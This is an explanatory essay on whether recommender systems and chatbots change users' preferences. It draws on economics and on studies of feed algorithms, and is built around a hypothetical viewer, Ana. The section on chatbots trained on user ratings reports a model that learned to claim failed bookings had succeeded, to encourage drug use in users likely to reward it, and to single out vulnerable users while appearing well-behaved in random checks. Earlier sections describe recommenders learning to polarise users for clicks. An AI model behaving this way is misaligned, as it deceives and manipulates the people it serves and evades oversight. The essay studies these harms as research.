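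The psychologist Leon Festinger described another mechanism. He thought that people try to make their opinions fit what they do. If a factory promotes a worker to foreman, he has to give orders, which clashes with the views he held as a worker. Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen fairly quickly. He may well have welcomed the promotion, but he didn't accept it in order to change his opinions.

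Bowles finds most of these effects plausible, but says that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. In many of his examples, values changed at about the same time as an institution, such as the rise of feminist values as more women took paid jobs. The jobs could have changed the values, the values could have led more women to take jobs, or both.

His most useful idea for Ana's case is about which institutions have a reason to change people. A fruit seller only needs to know that his customers can pay. An employer who keeps workers for life gains if they come to take pride in the job, because no contract can specify how hard they will work, and he has decades to encourage that pride. Ana's video service resembles this employer more than the fruit seller, because her subscription doesn't say how much she will watch and the relationship lasts for years.

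In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) try to account for skill and taste together. They argue that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, so practising something can lead to liking it. Preferences also influence behaviour, which in turn produces new preferences. Stigler and Becker offer Ana's growing skill with clips as an alternative to a change in her preferences, but on this view it would be one cause of that change. Franklin and colleagues present their framework as preliminary and in need of research. It clarifies what to look for but doesn't show how large any of these effects are.

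### What Ana would do if the service closed

Suppose the video service shut down tomorrow. If it had changed only Ana's options, she would go back to woodworking as soon as someone offered her lessons again. Stigler and Becker would instead expect three years of clips to have a lasting effect on her. Bowles would too, but he disagrees with them about where that effect would appear.

If she has built up a skill, she will look for places to use it. Another service with the same performers would suit her very well. If there were no such service, laughs would become harder to get again, and she would gradually learn to enjoy something else, faster at 25 than at 70. Stigler and Becker explain that young people have fewer old skills to abandon and more years to benefit from new ones, so they can respond more strongly to a permanent change without being any more flexible by nature.

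But if the service gave Ana a taste for quick rewards, she would also show it where her knowledge of clips is useless. She might give up on novels after ten pages, or find her friends' stories too long. Such behaviour would pass Bowles's test. A defender of fixed tastes could still reply that patience is a skill too, and that Ana lost some of hers through lack of practice. Both explanations then predict the same behaviour and imply that the service changed Ana, so the choice between them matters mainly to economic theorists.

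### When an institution did close

From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist regime that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a lot of income, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In 1990 the Communist regime ended, and both groups came under the same government.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the division of Germany as a natural experiment. An economic system usually reflects partly what people already want, so it is hard to tell whether the system shaped them or they shaped it. Ordinary Germans hadn't chosen the border, so the two economists compared what East and West Germans wanted from the state after reunification.

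Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. Econlib (2005) pointed out that one might have expected people who had suffered under Communism to reject anything associated with it. East Germans might have had more to gain from redistribution, but the difference remained after the economists took economic incentives into account. It was especially large among older people, who had spent more years under the regime. East Germans' preferences were also moving towards those of West Germans, and the economists calculated that at that pace the gap would close in one to two generations.

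That forecast now looks optimistic. Twenty-seven years after reunification, East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans did, and the gap was closing more slowly than before. Evidence from people born after 1990 suggests that parents pass the preference on to their children.

Stigler and Becker would also have predicted the pattern among older people, so it is weaker support for Bowles than it seems. Older East Germans had spent decades learning to live in a planned economy and had fewer years left to benefit from learning anything else. Stigler and Becker would find the younger generation harder to explain, because someone born in Leipzig in 1992 has no experience of a planned economy. Bowles could explain it, since learning from parents is one of the routes he describes.

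This may be a change in tastes, but it could also be a change in beliefs or norms. A person who thinks that people get rich by luck will usually want more redistribution than someone who thinks they get rich by working hard, even if both care equally about the poor. And if everyone in a town says that the state should look after the unemployed, it is easier to agree than to argue. An East German who moved to Munich and kept her views among neighbours who didn't share them would be better evidence of a changed taste than one who stayed at home. The study provides stronger evidence of a lasting difference in what people want the state to do than of the reason for it.

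It also leaves open which part of life under Communism made the difference. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that circulated the study, mentions indoctrination as a possible cause, such as teaching the virtues of Communism in schools. That would mean the regime steered people on purpose, but people may instead have simply got used to guaranteed jobs and cheap rents, which would be closer to the case of a video service.

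The comparison also has an important weakness, because it uses West Germans to estimate what East Germans would have wanted without Communism. If the two regions already had different politics before 1945, or if the people who most disliked the regime left for the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, some of the gap would exist even if Communism hadn't changed anyone's preferences. The gap is larger among people who lived under Communism longer, which makes it less likely that earlier differences explain all of it, but they could still explain part.

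East Germans who want more redistribution and West Germans who want less would presumably disagree about whether the change was for the better, since each group thinks its own view is right. Their answers wouldn't show whether they are glad of how they came to hold those views. Someone can believe in a generous welfare state and still resent the school that drilled that belief into her.

### Can a chain of improvements lead back to the start?

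East Germans came to favour roughly what they were used to. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker thinks preferences generally work this way, and that this should reassure people who worry about changing preferences. He calls such preferences adaptive and also uses the term "preference conservatism". *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) links the idea to the philosopher Jon Elster's account of sour grapes, in which people discount what they can't have.

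His definition compares two options at a time. If a person prefers a new option while still used to the old one, they must also prefer it once they are used to the new one. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) gives the example of someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, and who still prefers Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case of this definition.

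Von Weizsäcker proved that under certain conditions, people with adaptive preferences can't go round in a circle through a series of changes, each of which they prefer when they make it. If someone did go round in a circle and paid a dollar for each change, she would end up where she began, a few dollars poorer, despite having agreed to every step.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that we can put a number on how much an option is worth to someone, and that an option is worth most to her when she is used to it. Suppose Ana is used to lessons, which are worth 8 to her, and documentaries look like a 9, so she switches. Once she is used to documentaries they are worth 10, but clips look like an 11, so she switches again, and eventually clips are worth 12. She would welcome a switch back to lessons only if they were worth more than 12 to her, but they were worth only 8 when she was used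 to them, and by assumption they can't be worth more now. Each welcome switch raises the value of what she has, and getting used to it never lowers that value, so such switches can't take her back to where she began.

A pessimist can deny the assumption that people come to prefer what they are used to, since some people get bored. Suppose whatever Ana is used to is worth 5 to her, and whatever she has been away from is worth 8. Then she will keep switching between lessons and clips for as long as anyone collects the dollar. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" and accepts that somebody could lead a person who has them through repeated switches without any real improvement. A feed that always has something new seems well suited to a person who likes change for its own sake.

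Von Weizsäcker supports his assumption with research on consumer demand, which finds that people who bought more of a good in the past tend to want more of it now. But people can want more of something even as they enjoy it less. Stigler and Becker's heroin user, for example, takes more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. He may still rank heroin further and further above everything else, which is all the definition of adaptive preferences requires, but he doesn't fit the numbers in the simple proof. So evidence of habits supports the definition without showing that people become happier with what they are used to.

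The general proof does without the numbers, but it has to pay for this with other assumptions. Von Weizsäcker gives an example that shows why. In terms of Ana's evenings, it looks like this:

| What Ana is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Lessons | documentaries, lessons, clips |
| Documentaries | clips, documentaries, lessons |
| Clips | lessons, clips, documentaries |

Each ranking makes sense on its own, and her preferences are adaptive, because she still approves of every switch after she makes it. Yet she goes from lessons to documentaries to clips and back to lessons.

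To exclude such cases, the proof assumes that options come in amounts that people can mix, that small changes in an option or in a person's preferences never cause sudden jumps in how she ranks things, and that she prefers more to less. It also assumes that if she can get from lessons to clips by way of documentaries, welcoming each step, she can also get there through some mixture of lessons and clips. This fails in the table because there are no mixtures, and only the detour through documentaries makes clips attractive to her.

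This assumption matters a great deal for the leash hypothesis, because a person who dislikes an outcome may come to like it only after passing through something quite different. If a service leads people to short clips this way, the theorem doesn't cover them, and they could go in circles even though their preferences are adaptive.

### What counts as an improvement?

Even if the theorem holds, it guarantees only that Ana can't get back to where she started through steps she welcomes. She could still end up somewhere she wouldn't have liked.

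Suppose Ana prefers lessons to two hours of clips while she is used to lessons, but prefers the clips once she is used to them. Von Weizsäcker asks what an economist should say about such a case, since she prefers whichever option she is used to. He counts the clips as the better option if small steps, each welcome when she takes it, lead from lessons to clips and no such steps lead back.

In the argument from small steps, almost exactly this situation is a reason to distrust Ana's agreement, but von Weizsäcker considers it progress.

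He gets there through what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which says that people would rather follow a series of improvements than stay where they are, even though they know their preferences will change on the way. He considers this a rather weak assumption, and for rising incomes it may be. Few people would turn down a series of pay rises for fear that their tastes would change. But Ana, on the day she subscribed, would probably have preferred to stay where she was. A pessimist can therefore accept all the mathematics and reject the axiom. The mathematics would still show that Ana's changes don't lead her back to where she started, but not that they make her better off.

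Von Weizsäcker is comfortable with producers leading their customers. He thinks a society that put every change to a majority vote would stagnate, because most people prefer what they already have. Markets let an entrepreneur introduce a product that most people would have rejected in advance, in the expectation that they will come to like it. His example is Steve Jobs at Apple. Once customers buy the product in large numbers, he treats their purchases as a sign that they now agree it was a good idea, but the restaurant with the salty soup could offer the same evidence.

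### Getting stuck in a worse place

The most serious difficulty, which von Weizsäcker lists among his open problems, is that where a person ends up may depend on where she began. With the same income and the same prices, Ana might settle into evenings of clips or evenings of woodworking, and not want to leave either. Woodworking might be better in his sense, because she could get there from the clips by steps she would welcome. But those steps might at first take more time or money than she has, so she would have to borrow until her preferences caught up. If she doesn't know that such a path exists, she will try a small change, find that it makes things worse, and stay where she is.

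Von Weizsäcker suspects that whole countries get stuck like this. Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for health care in different ways, and he thinks each population strongly prefers its own arrangement. At most one of the three can be the best by his measure (unless they tie), yet he doubts voters in any of them could be persuaded to switch. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he treats this preference for the status quo as something institutions need to be stable and legitimate. It can both stabilize institutions and leave countries stuck, because it protects mediocre institutions as well as good ones.

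People who start on one side of a dividing point between the two resting places drift towards the clips, and those who start on the other side drift towards the workshop. Von Weizsäcker sees that a seller could profit from pushing people across that point, so he suggests judging advertising by whether the customer would have settled somewhere better without it. He doubts that advertisements for harmless products keep people from settling somewhere better, but he thinks cigarette advertising might. A smoker may be stuck in a habit that he would leave, by steps he would welcome, if he had the willpower or some help. If an advertisement led him into that habit, it harmed him even though he now prefers to smoke.

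The test compares a person with her baseline, so applying it is as hard as testing any other claim about what would have happened. It also shows that a service might need to push only a little. If Ana was close to the watershed when she subscribed, a few weeks of well-chosen clips could have moved her across it, and her own habits would have completed the change. Anyone who studied her in the third year would find a contented customer and no sign of pressure.

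## How a system that maximises response can gain by changing its user

Nobody at the service has to want Ana to cross the point beyond which her own habits do the rest. The steering can come about like this:

1. Engineers score a recommender system on its users' responses.
2. Ana's responses depend on her preferences.
3. What the system shows her changes those preferences.
4. The system can therefore score higher either by finding videos that suit Ana, or by changing Ana until the videos suit her.
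5. Training keeps whatever raised the score, and the score is the same by either route.

Franklin and colleagues call the change in preferences an externality, a side effect that the service doesn't count because its score records only the extra clicks.

Suppose Ana's response to craft videos is 0.6 a day. Her response to short clips starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with each day of clips, up to 0.9.

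| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft videos, total so far | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Clips, that day | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clips, total so far | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 4.55 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

A system that maximises each day's response shows a craft video, because the response to it is 0.6 and the response to a clip is only 0.5. It makes the same choice every day, since the response to clips rises only if the user is shown some, and it gets a total response of 6.0 over ten days. A system that plans over the ten days shows clips throughout and gets 7.2. Its response is slightly lower on the first two days, but later gains more than make up the difference.

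The result depends on how far ahead the system looks, how much weight it gives later days, and how easily Ana changes. Over five days the two plans tie, and over any longer period clips win. If each day counts for less than about 70 per cent of the day before, craft videos win even over ten days. If a day of clips raised Ana's response by less than about 0.022, the planning system would show her craft videos too.

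The system can plan without a theory of Ana. Engineers can train it with reinforcement learning, a method that finds by trial and error which series of actions brings the largest total reward. If thousands of earlier users responded more to clips after a week of seeing them, the system can learn this pattern even if nothing in it represents a change in taste.

A short-sighted system isn't necessarily safe either, because it can extend a change that it would not have started. Suppose a holiday promotion puts clips on Ana's screen for three days. On the fourth day clips earn 0.65, so the system that maximises only today's response now shows clips too, and keeps showing them until she reaches 0.9.

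The extra 1.2 is a gain in response. Whether Ana is also better off depends on whether we judge by the standard she held before the change or the one she held after it.

### When short-sighted systems act as if they planned

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether making a system count only today's response removes the reward for changing people. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. This can be harmless, as when a device that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is what people buy it for.

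In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. The incentive to show Ana clips is present in both versions of the example, but hidden from the system that counts one day at a time.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether such incentives stay hidden using a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, which is the same kind of trade-off as with the clips. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect.

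Ordinary learners defected, as intended. Then the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still optimised only its current reward. But copies that had happened to cooperate were receiving the benefits when the scores were compared, so they scored higher and were copied, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

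A company does something similar when it tries several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most viewers after three months. Even if each version counted only today's clicks, the company would still be selecting for any effect on people over those three months that increases the number of viewers.

Krueger and colleagues also found a failure without an outer layer. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, continued to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though they had set it to ignore future rewards. A learner that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, so it credits the second action with a reward that the first produced.

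They then built a toy news service. Showing a type of user an article always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users whose interests matched what they saw came back more often than others. Over 20 runs, with population-based training, the recommender became more accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

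This service could gain by changing its users or by losing the ones who were hard to predict. If it only loses them, it hasn't changed anyone's preferences, however far the audience's average taste shifts. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that a system may be harmless partly because its accuracy is low.

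As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner from one copy of the environment to another, so that another learner received the benefits of its earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

### Polarise first, please later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for whether a system exploits its influence over people. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users later prefer. If the two would recommend different things in at least one situation, the original system exploits what they call user tampering. The planning system in Ana's example fails this test because it would have shown her craft videos in a world where clips stayed at 0.5 however many she watched.

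Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation in which a Q-learning system made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent. They simplified this rule from studies which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

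With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what kind of user they were. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, because in this simulation nothing it showed them would have made them more partisan. It also followed the three stages with kinds of users that were absent from its training.

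A much cruder system got about as much response. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept settling on the manipulative strategy when a fairly innocent one would have done nearly as well. But tampering therefore added little response here, so a company could have given it up without losing much. In Ana's example tampering raises response by 20 per cent, which a company would find harder to give up.

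One possible fix is to score the system against a fixed record of what the user originally liked, so that changing her preferences no longer raises its score. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if she takes up politics on her own, the system will keep serving her old preferences. To avoid this, engineers would have to distinguish the changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

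### Putting a price on changing people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone deploys it. The researchers train a neural network on records of what a service showed people and what they chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices turns that estimate into a predicted choice, which the researchers can check against the real one. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they use the network to simulate a user's choice, add it to the user's history and repeat.

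The method was tested on simulated users because real preferences cannot be observed. Each user's taste and each item is represented by a direction on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are opposed. After every choice, a user adopts new preferences, favouring convenient ones. In judging convenience, she gives a weight of 0.9 to how well the feed she expects would suit her present taste and 0.1 to how well it would suit the new one.

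All the users start at around 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, and most predictable at 270. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it gains by moving them there.

Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline the preferences that the same users would develop with a random feed. These drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users' preferences the other way, to 270 degrees, and a short-sighted one pushed them in the same direction more weakly. They then trained a third recommender that also earned credit for items that would have suited users' starting preferences and their random-feed preferences. The table gives total engagement by each standard.

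| Recommender | By users' current preferences | By their starting preferences | By their random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system scored highest on engagement, the only standard that a service normally measures. Judged by its users' initial preferences, however, what it gave them had slightly negative value. The penalty largely corrected this, with a loss of engagement that Carroll and colleagues call slight. Engagement was about 8 per cent lower than under the short-sighted system but 30 per cent lower than under the planning one, which a company used to the planning system's score of 7.49 might consider a substantial loss.

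A random feed is also an odd baseline for Ana. It removes the system's selection but still has her on the sofa watching videos, when without the service she might have been in her workshop. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a rough substitute for a user nobody can observe, one who could take in everything on offer and choose freely from it.

Krueger and colleagues would have a different worry about the penalty, that it could give a system an incentive to keep people as they are. They often prefer just to remove the system's incentive to change people, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Carroll and colleagues agree that a system shouldn't actively hold preferences still, which is one reason they combine several standards instead of relying on the starting preferences alone.

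The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the planning system, which manipulated people. The network predicted that this system would score 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. An auditor with only the forecast would have picked the right system but thought the planning system was fairly harmless.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs up

Later tests moved from feeds to language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the response might be a thumbs up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start. Within a few rounds, it had learned to act harmfully when doing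 so earned better ratings.

When a flight booking failed, for example, the model claimed that it had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It encouraged people who said they wanted to take drugs, if they were likely to thank it. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, it learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly. These simulated users were fairly easy to recognise, because the researchers had another model write backgrounds that made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Still, anyone who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behaviour.

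Most of this exploits preferences that people already had. Giving a user the approval they want for a bad idea doesn't change what they want. The case closest to the leash involves users who are undecided about something, such as whether to try smoking. In the simulation, those who go ahead enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It gained by changing what users did, as in Ana's example. But because it did so by withholding facts, it changed beliefs more clearly than tastes, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the set-up unrealistic.

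None of the conversations lasted longer than two turns. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a system to find a weakness in people and exploit it immediately. It doesn't test whether training would teach a system a strategy that takes months to work.

Attempts to fix the problem had discouraging results. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

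### Drift without a plan

According to a rival account, a chatbot and its user adapt to each other and, over a long enough time, end up in a state that neither planned.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives good evidence that models can adapt quickly. In comparisons judged by a user's preferences, a model that learned from ongoing conversations with that user started level with its rival, then won over 85 per cent after 50 interactions and over 95 per cent after 200. In another run, the researchers introduced three preferences, 500 interactions apart, and the model learned each new one without forgetting the old. But the researchers wrote the preferences and decided when to change them, so the model had no way to influence what the user preferred.

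Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes how the whole loop might work. A chatbot responds to both a message and what it infers from it. Its replies contain those inferences and remain in the conversation, so later inferences draw on them. If the user approves, those inferences become more firmly established. Gradually, the replies depend more on the conversation's history and less on the user's latest message.

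In Yao's invented scene, an exhausted office worker tells her assistant several times that she doesn't want to write a report that night. Their earlier conversations suggest that she is afraid of losing her job, so the assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. She eventually writes it, feels rather proud and trusts the assistant more than before.

In Yao's account, the chatbot's behaviour drifts, while the worker's preferences may stay the same. To argue that a user could drift too, Yao cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which a perfectly rational user can gradually come to believe something false, but this is again a change in beliefs rather than preferences. Yao also suggests that chatbots select whichever reply is most likely to keep the user talking. If so, there is still an incentive to change the user, and Yao's account differs less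 from the incentive-based explanation than it seems to. A version without that incentive needs only that users who dislike the replies leave, while those who stay keep refining the replies.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put mutual adaptation into equations. An assistant keeps a record, M, of its user's values, V. At each step the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user, and the user moves a fraction α of the way towards the record:

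M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + other influences

This example leaves out the other influences on Ana, which are friends, random exploration and lessons from experience. She decides that craft matters to her after all, so her value jumps from 0 to 10 on some scale while her assistant's record of it is still 0. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, her value falls to 9 as the record rises to 2, then to 8.3 as the record rises to 3.4. The two converge at about 6.7, so Ana loses a third of the change even though the assistant was only adjusting to match her.

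Once the model includes experience again, her loss need not be permanent, but she changes more slowly. Suppose the world changes at a steady speed v, and experience moves her a fraction w of the way towards values that suit it. Without an assistant, she lags behind the world by v/w. With one, she lags by (v/w)(1 + α/λ), which is 1.5 times as far with the same numbers. An assistant that updates its record faster does less damage, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend systems that adapt. Their main fear is value lock-in, in which people and their assistants continue to agree with each other while the values of both become less suited to the world.

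An incentive to raise response moves people towards the most profitable tastes, wherever they started, as Carroll and colleagues' planning system gathered its users around one point. The assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' model instead pulls people back towards their own past. That pull could explain why Ana was still watching lessons on dovetail joints after three years, but not why she stopped. If planning causes the drift, making the system more short-sighted should reduce it, but Tomašev and colleagues' model has no planning to remove.

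### Did the researchers find only what they put in?

The obvious objection to nearly all this work is that the researchers designed the simulated users to be open to influence, so showing that a system influenced them teaches us little about real people. Krueger and colleagues state that drift occurs in their news service by construction. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing articles polarise users. Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences. Tomašev and colleagues included the pull towards the assistant's record as a term in their equation.

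You may still have learned something about the training. Krueger and colleagues reply that they were asking whether a change of algorithm increases the drift, and the answer could have been no. Their ordinary learners did not exploit the same opportunity. In the polarisation study, the rule made a detour through articles that users disliked possible, but nobody programmed the system to take it. The system learned to do so in training, and only with users it could affect.

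Carroll and colleagues also reply that their method learns how preferences change from records of behaviour, so a company could apply it to real people without anyone writing the rule by hand. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't support the result that planning drives users to 270 degrees, because that result came from simulated users whose rule the researchers wrote.

Even the method has to assume how preferences lead to choices. Franklin and colleagues mention a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that behaviour alone can't reveal both what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it. If Ana picks clips because she is tired, a method that assumes she picks what she likes best will wrongly infer that her taste has changed. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong assumption also made the network worse at predicting choices, which gives engineers some warning. But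 two different sets of preferences can still lead to the same choices.

The simulations can't show how large the effect is. The 0.05 that each day of clips adds to Ana's response was made up, and the real figure has to come from experiments on people.

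## Experiments on how far feeds and chatbots move people

An experiment can supply the baseline that Ana's story lacks. If researchers randomly assign thousands of people to one of two feeds, the groups start out alike on average and are exposed to the same outside events. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference. This can show how far a feed moves people on average, but not what would have become of Ana without her video service.

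People's opinions, habits and attachments can change while their tastes stay the same. Ana might change her opinion of a war, get into the habit of following new accounts, or grow so attached to a chatbot that she is sad when it goes offline.

### Switching a feed off

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The comparison group kept the usual feed, whose posts an algorithm selects and orders. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people with the chronological feed saw a substantially different mix of political posts and engaged less with the platforms, but the academics detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

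Research on YouTube had similar results. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) imitated YouTube's interface and gave some people more partisan recommendations than others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found that these recommendations had only limited effects, and they detected no polarization of attitudes.

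This is good evidence against the popular story that a few slanted recommendations can send a viewer down a rabbit hole in one evening. It is much less informative about Ana, because participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where some of the researchers work. At two hours a day for three years, Ana watches more than 5,000 times as much.

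The Meta study lasted longer, but its participants were already used to an algorithmic feed, so it tested what happens when the algorithm stops. If the restaurant with the salty soup cut the salt for a few weeks and its regulars still asked for more, that wouldn't rule out the restaurant's influence on their taste for salt.

### Switching a feed on

To measure the effect of switching on an algorithmic feed, researchers need people who aren't using one yet. X, formerly Twitter, had such users in 2023 because it let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. That summer, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users, of whom 76 per cent were on the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

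This produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm off with those who left it on.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. For comparison, men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.12 on height would be a little under a centimetre.

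| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
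| Conservative accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, everything but the zero for partisanship is statistically significant.

These shifts are small for one person but noticeable across a large group. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6 to 25.2 per cent. It lowered the share with a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 percentage points. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to be sure.

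The direction of the change matches what the algorithm showed people. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithm favoured posts that attract a response, and the posts it showed had on average almost five times as many likes as those on the chronological feed. It also showed more posts from political activists, less than half as many from news organisations, and somewhat more conservative content. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm prioritised right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. So the steering may have begun without anyone intending it, although the experiment can't show what X's engineers or owners wanted.

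### Does the change reverse?

The combined attitudes in the right-hand column moved by +0.02 when the algorithm was switched off. They would have moved by about −0.12 if switching it off undid the effect of switching it on. The switch-off half of the experiment had three times as many people as the switch-on half, so chance is unlikely to have hidden an effect that large.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. After the seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the algorithm had changed these users' chronological feeds too. The researchers estimate that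 those feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than they would have if the users had never switched the algorithm on.

Someone who goes back to the chronological feed therefore doesn't get her old feed back. If the algorithm showed her an activist's posts and she pressed "follow", those posts keep appearing after she switches. This is a fairly literal counterpart to von Weizsäcker's worry about sellers who push a customer across a dividing point, after which her own habits carry her the rest of the way.

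This also suggests another explanation for the Meta result. Users who were taken off the algorithmic feed kept the accounts they had followed while using it, so the algorithm's earlier influence on their attitudes may have persisted. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the followed accounts. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarization. In 2020 it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

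But nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Different people made each switch, and the two groups might respond differently. The chronological group had actively chosen their feed, were slightly older, more often had a college degree, and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the difference after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they can't rule out that people who choose their own feed differ in some unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control.

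The experiment is therefore some evidence that the change does not reverse by itself within weeks, but it did not test reversal in anyone. A direct test would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, switch them back, and then survey them again.

Seven weeks on the feed also did not change party loyalties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may need far longer to shift. Political identity isn't completely rigid, however. In a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants, researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

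### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Unlike a feed, which influences people through other people's posts, a chatbot can argue with one person directly, and it does this very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The conversation typically took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

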